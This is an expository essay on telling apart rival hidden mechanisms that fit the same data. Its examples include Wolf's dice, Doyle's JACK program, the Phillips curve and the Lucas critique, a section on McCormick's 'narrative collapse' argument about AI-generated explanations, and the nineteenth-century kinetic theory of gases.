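The third-row model can match any die that the second-row model can, but its score is about fifty times lower. Its extra freedom barely improves the fit, because the 1-6 pair and the 2-5 pair came up about equally often. The highest-scoring model includes both a cutting defect and a pip defect, and its score is about 6,000 times that of the model with six free faces.

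The winning model is slightly odd, though. If missing ivory makes 6 more common than 1, it should also make 5 more common than 2, but the winning model leaves that out. The model that includes this effect scores only six times lower. Anyone confident about the physics could reasonably start with odds of ten to one in favour of that model, and would still prefer it after seeing the data.

Commenters on Wentworth's post questioned the priors. One asked why a perfectly fair die should be a hypothesis at all, since no real die is perfect. Wentworth answered that "fair" was a convenient approximation to "very nearly fair". Another wanted a prior that favoured small biases, because Wolf presumably thought he had bought ordinary dice. No sensible prior would overcome the factor of 10⁵⁰ against the fair die. The factor of 6,000 is less secure, because the model with six free faces scores badly partly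 from giving some prior probability to dice that hardly ever show a 6. A prior concentrated near one sixth would reduce that penalty.

Rau reaches a similar ranking with a rule of thumb that an extra quantity is worth adding only if it lowers chi-squared by much more than the natural logarithm of the number of tosses. Here that logarithm is about 10. Jaynes's two quantities lower chi-squared by 131 each, while three more, enough to fit every face exactly, would lower it by only 3 each. By this rule there isn't enough evidence to add a third defect, even though there was a weak sign of one in the significance test.

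### A program that guesses what is inside a tyre gauge

Jaynes had to think of the two defects himself. In the 1980s Richard Doyle, a researcher at MIT, wrote a program called JACK that generates hypotheses about the insides of household devices. *A Set of Constraints for Reasoning in the Physical System Domain* (Doyle, 1988) and *Reasoning About Hidden Mechanisms* (Doyle, 1989) describe the program.

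His main example is a pocket tyre gauge. When someone presses it onto a tyre's valve, a slide moves out of the cylinder and stops partway. When they take the gauge off, the slide stays where it is, but a finger can easily push it back in. This is surprisingly hard to explain. If air pressure pushes the slide out, something must stop it partway, most obviously a spring. But a spring should pull the slide back in as soon as the pressure is gone.

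The spring is attached to a hidden piston, which touches the slide but isn't attached to it. Air from the tyre pushes the piston and the slide outwards until the spring balances the air. When the gauge is taken off the tyre, the spring pulls the piston back, and the slide stays where it is.

JACK starts with a timeline of what an observer can see and a list of 50 mechanisms, such as springs, valves, gas flow and thermal expansion. It links causes to effects by chains of these mechanisms, adding unseen events where necessary, and discards any chain that breaks one of nine constraints:

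- Type: the mechanism must turn the right kind of cause into the right kind of effect, such as motion into motion.
- Delay: a rigid link acts at once, so it can't explain an effect that comes later.
- Sign: a rise in temperature can explain a rise in pressure but not a fall.
- Direction: a spring can reverse a motion, and a rigid link can't.
- Magnitude: a rigid link passes on the whole of a motion, so the two motions must be equally large.
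- Alignment: heat flows only from the warmer place to the cooler one.
- Bias: a ratchet allows movement in only one direction.
- Displacement: thermal expansion happens within one object, so it can't move another without some further link.
- Medium: gas can't flow between two objects that nothing joins.

JACK also orders the forms of explanation and uses that order to control which hypotheses it generates. The simplest form is a single chain of causes. In other forms, two chains interact, and either they balance each other or one switches the other off. JACK tries the two-chain forms when an effect that should have continued drops to zero, as the slide's motion does.

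If two chains interact and each has up to five mechanisms, the 50 mechanisms allow roughly 50¹⁰, or 10¹⁷, hypotheses. JACK admits 103 for the tyre gauge, 4 for a bicycle drive, 28 for a toaster, 263 for a refrigerator and 517 for a home heating system. Doyle attributes three or four of the powers of ten in this reduction to the ordering, together with a method that begins with less detailed descriptions. The physical constraints account for most of the rest.

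The 103 are only the first candidates, and further observations exclude some of them. One has the hidden spring and piston, another has a valve that the moving piston closes to cut off the air, and in a third the piston engages a latch that stops the slide. The slide stays out when the gauge leaves the tyre, which excludes a rigid link between a spring-loaded piston and the slide. A ratchet would still fit that observation, but it is excluded because the slide can be pushed in by hand. Simple contact between the piston and the slide fits all of these observations.

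None of this shows whether a spring or a valve stops the slide, but trying the gauge on a second tyre at a different pressure probably would. A valve that shuts at a fixed point should stop the slide in the same place each time, whereas a spring has to stretch further to balance a higher pressure.

### When the background knowledge is wrong

JACK can find only mechanisms that somebody put on its list, and Doyle left out electronics. *Hypothesizing Device Mechanisms* (Doyle, 1988) describes how the program explains why a second piece of toast comes out lighter than the first. If the toaster had a chip that shortened the second round, JACK could still offer explanations, but all of them would be wrong. The approach also relies on the devices being designed, as Doyle (1987) stated at the outset, because mechanisms produced by evolution or accident need not follow a designer's habits.

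A rule that is nearly true can still exclude the right answer. JACK's delay constraint assumes that rigid links act instantly, but slack in Wentworth's gearbox causes a pause. If an observer recorded that pause on the timeline, JACK would reject a rigid link between crank and wheel, even though the box is full of meshing gears.

Bayesian comparison has the same weakness, since it ranks only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. Rau notes that if nobody had proposed the two defects, the method would have chosen the model with six free faces over the fair-die model, and the investigation might have stopped there. In his words, it "cannot replace the creative act of coming up with suitable candidates".

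The winning model of the die also leaves its physical explanation unconfirmed. The formulas contain no lengths. The model scores well because it gives 3 and 4 the same frequency, lower than that of the other faces, and a long axis is one way to get that pattern. Heavily rounded edges around the 3 and 4 faces might also produce it by making those faces smaller, in which case the calliper would find three equal axes.

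The best reply is that people can test background knowledge on other systems. Doyle ran JACK on devices whose insides he knew, and the real design of the tyre gauge was among the hypotheses that survived. This is only modest evidence for the constraints, because he also chose the devices and wrote the list of mechanisms. Success on devices that someone else picked would be stronger evidence.

The explanations for the white die can also be tested on Wolf's red die, whose faces from 1 to 6 came up 3,407, 3,631, 3,176, 2,916, 3,448 and 3,422 times. The 3 and the 4 are again the two rarest faces, as expected if the same maker cut both dice in the same order. The pips explain the red die's results much less well. The 6 came up 686 times more than the 1 on the white die but only 15 times more on the red die, and on the red die's other two axes the face with fewer pips came up more often. Uneven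 ivory could have cancelled the effect of the pips in the red die, but it could also have unbalanced the white die, with the pips contributing very little.

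## Inflation and unemployment: rivals that agree until policy changes

Wolf always threw his dice the same way, so his tallies can't be used to test whether an explanation would hold under different conditions. Economists have records from before and after conditions changed, because governments and central banks sometimes change how they manage the economy. The best-known case concerns unemployment and inflation, the yearly rise in prices. A curve relating the two fitted most of a century of British data but became a poor guide to policy, and two economists had explained beforehand how it would fail.

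### Phillips's curve

Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, compared British unemployment with the yearly change in money wages, which are wages in pounds with no allowance for prices. He fitted a curve to averages from 1861 to 1913:

w = 9.638/u^1.394 − 0.9

Here w is wage growth and u is unemployment, both in per cent. Wages stay level when unemployment is about 5.5% and grow by 2% a year when it is a little under 2.5%. Phillips expected 2% wage growth to keep prices stable if output per worker also grew by 2% a year.

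The curve also matched data from outside the period it was fitted to. Between 1925 and 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94%. The curve implies that wages would fall by 0.56% a year, and they fell by 0.60%. For 1955 and 1956 it gives wage growth of 6.8% and 8.0%, and the actual figures were 6.9% and 7.9%. The 1950s match is a little less impressive than it looks, because Phillips used unemployment from seven months earlier, a delay he introduced after seeing the data. In 1951 wages rose by 10.5%, about twice what the curve implies. Phillips blamed sharply rising import prices, which his hypothesis treated as an exception.

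Phillips suggested a mechanism in which employers bid up wages when few people are looking for work, but he called his conclusions tentative. Other economists replaced wage growth with price inflation by assuming that firms add a fixed markup to their wage costs. According to Humphrey (1986), many people then read the curve as a lasting menu of combinations of inflation and unemployment. On this reading, a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. This treated the curve as a black-box law and assumed it would still hold after the government acted on it.

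### What people expect

Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, and Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, argued that it would not. Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, so their expectations about prices matter. A 3% raise increases real pay if prices stay stable but reduces it if they rise by 8%.

When prices rise faster than people expected, labour costs employers less than they had planned, so they hire more. Once people expect the higher inflation, they include it in wage agreements and the extra hiring stops. Unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, which depends on things like how hard it is to find out about vacancies.

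A simple version of this mechanism is

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, in per cent. While people expect 2%, this becomes u = 6 − 0.5π. An economist who plots the data from those years will find a perfect straight line.

Suppose the government holds inflation at 8%. The fitted line predicts that unemployment will stay at 2% permanently. The mechanism also predicts 2% at first, but then 3.5% once people expect 5% inflation, and 5% once they expect 8%. Unemployment would then be the same as it would have been at 2% inflation, but prices would be rising four times as fast.

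If inflation then drops back to 2% while people still expect 8%, unemployment rises to 8%, not the 5% that the fitted line predicts. Friedman's real-world example was Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75% a year. When the government brought the rate down to about 45%, wages kept rising faster than prices and unemployment rose sharply.

Phelps also explained why the curve had looked stable. Expected inflation had stayed within a small range, so studies of past data had probably averaged several curves that lay close together.

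He also considered an intermediate possibility, in which expected inflation shifts the curve by less than the full amount. For example, u = 5.2 − 0.5(π − 0.8πᵉ) gives the same line as the other two models as long as people expect 2% inflation.

| Model | While people expect 2% | Inflation at 8%, once people expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, taken as permanent | u = 6 − 0.5π | 2% unemployment |
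| Expectations count in part | u = 6 − 0.5π | 4.4% unemployment |
| Expectations count in full | u = 6 − 0.5π | 5% unemployment |

The three models are observationally equivalent until expectations move.

### The 1970s

Expectations soon did move. These are the yearly averages for the United States from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Year | Inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
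| 1967 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1971 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| 1983 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The 1960s figures look like a Phillips curve. After that, inflation and unemployment were often high together, contrary to the fitted curve. Inflation was almost the same in 1983 as in 1967, but unemployment was two and a half times as high. The mechanism predicts this higher unemployment when inflation falls faster than people expected.

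Oil prices complicate the evidence from that decade. They jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and such jumps can raise inflation and unemployment at the same time. Phillips had also made an exception for surges in import prices. But the relation had already begun to fail by 1971, before either jump, when both inflation and unemployment were higher than in 1962.

It is also unclear how much of the inflation came from policymakers who believed in the menu. In a 2002 comment on work by Christina and David Romer, Sargent reports their view that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had accepted the natural rate idea by 1970. On this account, its later mistakes came from misjudging the natural rate. Sargent thought the rate was hard to estimate because it is at best "a slowly moving hidden variable obscured in noise".

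### Lucas's critique

Economists had no direct observations of expected inflation, πᵉ, so they had to assume how people formed their expectations. In 1967 Robert Solow and James Tobin independently proposed testing the natural rate idea by treating expected inflation as a weighted sum of past inflation, with weights that add up to 1. They reasoned that if inflation jumped to a new level and stayed there, people would eventually expect that level. Using this test, Solow and Robert Gordon found that even expected inflation affected unemployment, and rejected the natural rate idea.

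In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, Thomas Sargent, an economist at the University of Minnesota, explained what was wrong with the test, using an example in which inflation tends to fade, so that the best forecast is 0.3 times last year's rate. If only surprises matter, and each point of surprise lowers unemployment by 0.5 points, then inflation contributes −0.5π + 0.15π₋₁ to unemployment, where π is this year's inflation and π₋₁ is last year's. Someone who wrongly assumes that people expect last year's rate to continue will conclude that each point of expected inflation lowers unemployment by 0.35 points, when the true effect is zero. Gordon's own estimates of this effect moved towards zero as he added more data.

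The correct weight depends on how inflation behaves, and that depends partly on policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this into a general criticism of the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The argument has three steps:

1. The equations in such a model summarise decisions that people make, such as how much to spend or what wage to accept.
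2. People's best decisions depend on what they expect, including how they expect policymakers to behave.
3. A change in the policy rule therefore changes the equations, so estimates made under the old rule can't show what the new rule would do.

In the example above, the constant in the fitted line is 5 + 0.5πᵉ, so it rises from 6 to 9 when expected inflation rises from 2% to 8%. The economist who treats the 6 as a fixed feature of the economy makes the error Lucas described.

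Lucas accepted that these models could forecast well over short periods, but argued that the features that made them do so had no bearing on whether they could evaluate a new policy. He wanted models built from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences, the available technology and limits on resources.

### Two theories with the same statistics

The critique explains how a black-box law can fail, but it doesn't identify the right mechanism. In *The observational equivalence of natural and unnatural rate theories of macroeconomics*, Sargent (1976) proved that two theories that imply opposite policies can fit the same data equally well.

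A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a central bank aims for higher inflation after a year of high unemployment. Write v for last year's unemployment minus 5. The bank aims for inflation of 2 + 0.4v and hits this target apart from small random errors. People know the rule, so πᵉ = 2 + 0.4v. Consider two theories of unemployment, each with the same random shocks added:

- Surprise theory: u = 5 + 0.6v − 0.5(π − πᵉ)
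- Direct theory: u = 5 + 0.8v − 0.5(π − 2)

In the surprise theory only unexpected inflation matters, while in the direct theory all inflation does. But substituting 2 + 0.4v for πᵉ turns the surprise theory's equation into the direct theory's. As with the sealed circuits, the equivalence is exact, so more years of data under the same rule would not distinguish the two theories.

The two theories lead to different advice. Suppose unemployment was 7% last year, so v is 2. Under the usual rule the bank aims for 2.8% inflation, and both theories predict 6.2% unemployment. An adviser who believes the direct theory would recommend a stronger response, 2 + 1.6v, which raises the inflation target to 5.2% and, according to that theory, lowers unemployment to 5%. According to the surprise theory, people who know the new rule will expect 5.2% inflation, so unemployment will still be 6.2%, and no other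 rule that people understand would lower it.

If the bank adopts the stronger rule, economists can use this intervention to test the two theories by estimating both equations again. If the surprise theory is right, the coefficient of v in the direct equation will rise from 0.8 to 1.4, while the surprise equation will stay the same. If the direct theory is right, its equation will stay the same and the 0.6 in the surprise equation will fall to zero.

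An economist who never sees the rule change needs an extra assumption to tell the theories apart. For example, suppose the bank is known to allow more inflation in election years, and the economist assumes that elections affect unemployment in no other way. The direct theory then predicts lower unemployment in those years, and the surprise theory does not. Data from a single rule could then separate them, but only for people who accept the assumption about elections.

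Salih Neftci and Sargent looked for actual changes in the policy rule. Using postwar quarterly US data on money and output, they found that monetary policy had changed in 1965, and tested whether each kind of equation stayed the same after it. For the direct equation, the probability of seeing so much apparent change by chance was 0.002. For the surprise equation it was 0.062, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. In monthly data for 1919 to 1940, with a change of policy after 1929, the probabilities were 0.008 for the direct equation and 0.076 for the surprise equation.

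The surprise equation did better both times but came close to failing the same test. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular" and noted that neither equation has to be stable.

### Invented agents and missing instability

Economists responded to Lucas by building models of people and firms that plan ahead. The parts of these built-up models can still be wrong. For example, many of the models treat the whole population as a single household that never misunderstands policy, although nobody has observed such a household.

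*All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) grants that Lucas had an important insight about evaluating policy, but applies his criticism to the kind of models he favoured. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon made an earlier version of this objection, which *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (1984) discusses. Lucas and Sargent treated a change of policy rule as a single, unexpected event. But people who forecast as well as these models assume would know that rules sometimes change, and would already have allowed for this under the old rule.

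The claim that only surprises matter has also been disputed. Robert Hall and Sargent wrote much later that real outcomes do not depend on the monetary policy rule. Equitable Growth's *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* objected that this ignored most of monetary economics, and cited the gold standard and inflation targets among the rules that make a difference.

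Other economists checked whether estimated equations change when policy changes. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature in 1995 and found almost no evidence that the Lucas critique mattered in practice. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer later found that some models with forward-looking agents were less stable across policy changes than older equations that used only past data.

Defenders of Lucas can answer the first finding by arguing that his critique implies a large shift only after a large policy change that people notice. In the central bank example, raising the response from 0.4v to 0.5v would move the number in the direct equation from 0.80 to 0.85, a shift that could easily be missed in a few decades of noisy data. Sargent also reported in the 1970s that the large statistical models then in use had not performed well when policy changed.

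Estrella and Fuhrer's result is harder to answer in this way, because the models that shifted were the ones meant to remain stable. It doesn't refute Lucas's reasoning, since there is no reason to expect a model with the wrong agents to be stable. But it means that including agents in a model is no evidence that the model will remain stable when policy changes, so researchers have to test that separately.

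### The curve today

Most economists now accept that expectations matter, and disagree more about how strongly unemployment affects inflation. The encyclopedia article *Phillips curve* notes that central banks still use the curve, and cites a 2022 study by Jonathon Hazell and colleagues that found only a small effect, even in the early 1980s. The study compared US states, which share one central bank, so a change in expectations of national policy affects every state and largely drops out of the comparison. The result suggests that inflation fell so fast in the early 1980s mainly because people came to expect a different policy.

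In *Does the Fed Still Believe in the NAIRU?*, Mason (2024) writes that the idea of a natural rate, a single unemployment rate that keeps inflation stable, was part of a consensus that has since weakened. The Federal Reserve accepted in its August 2025 strategy statement that employment can exceed current estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening stable prices.

Recent US figures also fit more than one explanation. Inflation fell from 8.0% in 2022 to 2.9% in 2024, while unemployment rose only from 3.6% to 4.0%. People's long-run expectations of inflation had stayed low, which would let inflation fall with a smaller rise in unemployment. Supply shortages were also easing, which would have lowered inflation anyway. We can't tell from the national totals alone how much each contributed.

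### A warning about machine-made explanations

Economists usually know that their data can fit several theories, but the statistician Tyler McCormick worries that people who use AI to find mechanisms will forget this. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that observational data generally can't single out one mechanism, especially when researchers have many indirect measurements and no experiments. He adds that language models tend to reduce the many remaining explanations to one fluent story, a problem he calls "narrative collapse".

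Part of his case is mathematical. Suppose two mechanisms produce the same data but give different answers to some question, such as whether a new inflation rule would reduce unemployment. Any method that uses only the data must give each answer with the same probability whichever mechanism is real. The probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1, so the method will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the mechanisms.

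He also ran a simulation based on Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance explains this ratio, but so does a rule that tosses two weighted coins for each pea, regardless of its parents, making it round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4. If a breeder crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, however, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, whereas the coin rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

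McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on the first kind of cross alone and had them predict the second. The networks that predicted best differed from their group's mean prediction by an average of 0.095, where 0 is complete agreement. On average, they assigned nearly half the probability to round yellow peas. When he added data from other crosses, with labels identifying each cross, the average difference fell to 0.029 and the predictions came close to Mendel's equal shares. The added data included the cross he was testing, so this improvement is less surprising than it sounds. It shows the value of doing the right experiment, but not that labels alone would have led the networks to the mechanism.

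A second simulation shows hidden disagreement more clearly. McCormick trained 22 models on data in which two inputs almost always moved together. All of them predicted new data of the same kind about equally well, but their predictions differed clearly when he changed one of those inputs and held the other constant.

Neither simulation involved a language model, and McCormick says it is an open empirical question how often narrative collapse happens. His evidence therefore supports the claim about underdetermination much more strongly than the claim about language models.

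His remedy is a set of reporting rules for anyone who claims to have found a mechanism. They should attach a "mechanism card" that lists their assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, what those assumptions are enough to establish, and at least one result that would prove the explanation wrong. If several explanations remain, they should report them all and say which conclusions hold under every one. They should also test the mechanism where rival explanations predict different results, for example by an intervention or in a new environment.

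McCormick allows researchers to choose the simplest explanation, as long as they say what they mean by "simplest" and which rivals they set aside. He also accepts that evidence can be useful without singling out one mechanism. For the central bank, an honest report under the old rule would give both 5% and 6.2% as possible results of the stronger policy and name a trial of that policy as the way to decide between them.

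## Gas laws and molecules: how a hidden mechanism came to be accepted

Physicists argued about molecules for much of the nineteenth century. By about 1910 nearly all of them accepted that molecules existed, although nobody had seen one. Over that time, several quite different kinds of experiment had started to agree on how many molecules there are in a given amount of a substance.

### What the gas law explains

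For most gases at ordinary pressures and temperatures,

pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature measured from absolute zero (−273°C), R a constant and n the amount of gas in moles. One mole is about 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen. If the temperature stays the same, so does pV, which is Boyle's law. The gas law is a black-box model, since anyone can measure these quantities without knowing what a gas consists of.

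Siegel and Craver (2023) argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that whether such a law explains anything depends on the question. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps to explain the pop, because warming the gas from 20°C to 50°C makes it expand by about 10%, and it would not have expanded if she had left it alone. A barometer reading, by contrast, predicts a storm but doesn't help to explain it, because smashing the barometer won't prevent the storm. But if the question is why gases expand when heated, the answer requires a mechanism, because the gas law only restates that fact more precisely.

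Some philosophers require more of an explanation. Wesley Salmon held that a causal explanation has to trace the physical contacts between things, so in his view the gas law didn't explain even why the balloon burst. Siegel and Craver's position is more sensible, because Anna can learn to keep the hair dryer away from balloons without knowing about molecules.

### Moving molecules

Suppose N molecules, each of mass m, fly about in a cubic box with sides of length L. One of them approaches the right-hand wall at speed vₓ.

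1. It bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
2. It has to cross the box twice before it hits that wall again, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ.
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives its average force on the wall, mvₓ²/L.
4. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure, Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L³. The angle brackets mean an average.
5. L³ is the volume. The molecules have no preferred direction, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average squared speed.

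The result is

pV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3

In *Illustrations of the Dynamical Theory of Gases* (1860), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell found that collisions between molecules do not affect the pressure of a gas, which is the same however far a molecule travels before it hits another.

If the average squared speed depends only on temperature, this is Boyle's law. The full gas law needs one more assumption, that absolute temperature is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy, m⟨v²⟩/2. Maxwell supported this assumption by calculating that when two kinds of molecule collide in the same vessel, they end up with the same average kinetic energy, just as two gases in contact end up at the same temperature. It follows that equal volumes of any two gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. Amedeo Avogadro had already proposed this in 1811 to explain how gases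 combine.

The formula also gives the speed of the molecules from outside measurements, because Nm is the mass of the gas, which we can weigh. *On the Dynamical Evidence of the Molecular Constitution of Bodies* (1875), Maxwell's lecture to chemists, gives 461 metres per second for oxygen at 0°C and 1,844 for hydrogen. But the formula doesn't give the number of molecules, N, or the mass of each, m, separately, because ten times as many molecules, each with a tenth of the mass, would produce the same pressure at the same speed.

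### Newton's particles at rest

Isaac Newton had already derived Boyle's law from particles that don't move at all, in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (1687). His particles push their neighbours away with a force k/d, where d is the distance between them. If N particles fill a volume V, each has a space of d³ = V/N to itself. A particle next to the wall then presses with a force of about k/d on a patch of area d². The pressure is k/d³, so

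pV = kN

If k rises in proportion to temperature, this also gives the full gas law, so measurements of pressure, volume and temperature can't distinguish this model from one with moving molecules. Newton left whether air really consists of such particles as a question for physics.

In his 1875 lecture, Maxwell explained that if the repulsion reached beyond the nearest neighbours, every pair of particles would add to the pressure. A two-litre vessel holds twice as many particles as a one-litre vessel filled to the same density, but about four times as many pairs, so the pressure in it would be twice as high, which doesn't happen with real gases.

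Newton had seen the problem himself, so he let the force act only between neighboring particles. This saves Boyle's law but requires a very odd force, which has to reach across a wide gap in a thin gas but stop at the next particle, a much shorter distance away, in a dense gas. The idea wasn't absurd, because, as Newton pointed out, an iron plate nearly cuts off the pull of a magnet. Background knowledge made his particles less plausible without refuting them. To get any further, physicists needed to use moving molecules to predict something other than pressure, volume and temperature.

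### Friction in thin air

Viscosity is the internal friction of a fluid. When one layer of gas slides over another, molecules from the fast layer move into the slow one and speed it up, while molecules from the slow layer move into the fast one and slow it down. This gives a viscosity of about one third of the product of the gas's density, the molecules' average speed, and the average distance they travel between collisions.

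Pumping out half the gas halves the number of molecules that cross between the layers. But each molecule then travels twice as far between collisions, so it comes from a layer whose speed differs by twice as much. The two effects cancel, so thin air should slow a swinging object as much as dense air does.

Maxwell calculated that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density. According to *New Foundations Laid by Maxwell and Boltzmann*, the only data at the time seemed to show that viscosity rises with density, and Maxwell expected his calculation to lead to a refutation of the kinetic theory. MacTutor's *James Clerk Maxwell* recounts that he and his wife, Katherine, instead confirmed the prediction by experiment in 1865. Maxwell described the apparatus to the Royal Society in *On the Viscosity or Internal Friction of Air and Other Gases*. Glass discs hung from a wire in a sealed chamber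 and twisted back and forth between fixed plates until the air gradually brought them to rest. The friction was the same at pressures from thirty inches of mercury down to half an inch.

This result is much better evidence for moving molecules than the gas law is. Maxwell hadn't built the theory to produce it, and it surprised him. Nothing in the gas law or in Newton's arrangement gives a reason to expect it.

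The experiment also refuted part of Maxwell's theory. If molecules were hard spheres, a gas's viscosity would rise with the square root of its absolute temperature, but he found that it rose in proportion to the temperature itself. In 1860 he had remarked that points with a strong, very short-range repulsion would give the same results as hard spheres. He now switched to molecules whose repulsion falls off more gradually, as the inverse fifth power of the distance. Later measurements of most gases fell between the predictions of his two versions. The claim that molecules move and collide survived, but how they collide remained an open question.

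### Molecules that should have absorbed more heat

A second prediction failed outright. It concerned the ratio of the heat a gas needs per degree of warming when it is free to expand to the heat it needs when its volume is fixed. According to the mechanics of the time, each independent way a molecule can move should take an equal share of the energy. If there are f such ways, the ratio should be (f + 2)/f.

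| Kind of molecule | f | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in three directions, never spins | 3 | 1.67 |
| Also spins about three axes | 6 | 1.33 |
| Air, as measured | | 1.40 |

Letting the molecules vibrate makes f larger and lowers the ratio further. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008) recounts that Maxwell concluded in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis", however well the rest of it worked. Fifteen years later, Maxwell still called it the greatest difficulty the theory had met.

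An f of 5 gives exactly 1.40. Ludwig Boltzmann proposed a molecule with f = 5, a rigid dumbbell that doesn't spin about its own length, but critics objected that he had no good reason to leave out the other motions. The light that gases give off was evidence that molecules do vibrate. Quantum theory explained decades later why vibration could be left out. A molecule can take up vibrational energy only in fixed amounts, and at room temperature collisions in air rarely supply enough for even one.

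The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued from cases like this, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), that an experimenter never tests a hypothesis on its own. The figure of 1.33 followed from several assumptions: the existence of molecules, Newton's mechanics, the equal sharing of energy and a guess about how molecules can move. The measurement meant that at least one of these was false, but nobody could work out which by logic alone. Maxwell suspected that the molecular hypothesis was wrong, but the error turned out to be in Newton's mechanics.

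The French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas had met the same difficulty much earlier. In the 1820s he measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, but the atomic weights he calculated from them did not fit the chemical evidence. By 1836 he wanted to "erase the word 'atom' from science". Van Fraassen argues convincingly that Dumas was complaining about measurements that didn't agree, though readers often take the remark as a philosophical objection to invisible things. The mismatch came from an extra assumption that a molecule of any elementary gas contains two atoms. Mercury vapour has one atom per molecule, and sulphur vapour at the temperature of his experiment has about six.

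### The case for waiting

With the theory in this state, a physicist could reasonably prefer laws that did not refer to atoms. The physicist Ernst Mach regarded atoms as at best a mental aid for summarising experience. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to base physical science on energy. Duhem thought that a physical theory should classify laws economically rather than explain them.

Their best example was thermodynamics. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of steam engines by treating heat as a fluid that drives an engine as it falls from hot to cold, much as water drives a mill. In this picture, all the heat that enters the engine comes out at the cold end. Rudolf Clausius saw in 1850 that this was wrong, because an engine turns some of the heat into work. He dropped the fluid but kept Carnot's main result, that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. In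 modern terms that efficiency is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the hotter absolute temperature and T₂ the cooler. An engine working between 100°C and 0°C can turn at most 27% of its heat into work, whatever it contains.

The general argument for waiting to propose a mechanism is that people find it hard to think about a bare regularity without a story behind it, so they borrow a mechanism from whatever is familiar at the time. They have explained the brain as a hydraulic machine, clockwork, a telegraph network and a computer. It would be better to find stable regularities first, because these give a later mechanism something firm to explain. Darwin built his theory of natural selection without knowing how inheritance works, and when he did guess at a mechanism for it, he guessed wrong. Mendel found his ratios without knowing what carried the traits.

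Rejecting a bad mechanism can also do damage. When chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, they lost interest in some real patterns it had connected, such as the properties metals share.

But a borrowed mechanism gives people something definite to check. Carnot reached a correct law with the help of a heat fluid that doesn't exist. The gas law alone would have given nobody a reason to test whether thin air is as viscous as dense air. Clausius's example supports separating laws from mechanisms more than it supports postponing the mechanisms. In the same decade, he became one of the founders of the theory of moving molecules, but he kept it apart from his thermodynamics so that a failure of one wouldn't bring down the other.

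Historians disagree about why some scientists opposed atoms. Van Fraassen cites Stephen Brush, who thinks they were mostly reacting against materialist science in general, and Penelope Maddy, who thinks the dispute was purely scientific. Van Fraassen adds that a dislike of hidden things can't fully explain their opposition, because Ostwald's programme also required assuming hidden forms of energy.

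### Grains that never settle

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that tiny grains in water jiggle constantly. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, describes how Louis-Georges Gouy ruled out the obvious causes in 1888. The motion was the same at night in a country cellar as by day near a busy street, so passing traffic didn't cause it. Neither evening out the water's temperature nor cutting the light to a thousandth of its intensity made a noticeable difference. Neighbouring grains also moved independently, however close they came, whereas a current would have carried them together.

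Perrin saw that Brownian motion was a problem for thermodynamics without molecules. A grain denser than water sometimes rises by itself, and the energy to lift it can only come from the heat of the surrounding water. The second law of thermodynamics, in its strict form, forbids this. People who doubted molecules had been able to hold that the law was exact, but they could now see an exception through a microscope, though the effect was far too small to lift anything useful.

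In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far the grains should wander if molecules are knocking them about:

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηrA)

Here x is the distance a grain moves along one direction in time t, η is the viscosity of the liquid, r is the radius of the grain and A is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. A grain one thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at 20°C, should typically move a little less than its own width in a second. In four seconds it should go only twice as far, because it keeps changing direction. *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* describes how Paul Langevin later reached the same formula more simply, by applying Newton's second law to a single grain.

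In early tests, Victor Henri's measurements disagreed with the formula. Perrin's student Chaudesaigues then tested it in 1908 and found excellent agreement, according to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein.

### Counting molecules

Everything in Einstein's formula except A is measurable, so watching grains in water is a way to count molecules. Other methods came earlier. Scientific American credits Josef Loschmidt, an Austrian schoolteacher, with the first estimate of how many molecules a given volume of gas contains, in 1865. In 1883 Lord Kelvin compared four lines of reasoning about the size of molecules, based on light, contact electricity, capillary attraction and the theory of gases. Merz (1906) reports that they agreed only to within a factor of about ten, and the opponents of atoms did not change their position.

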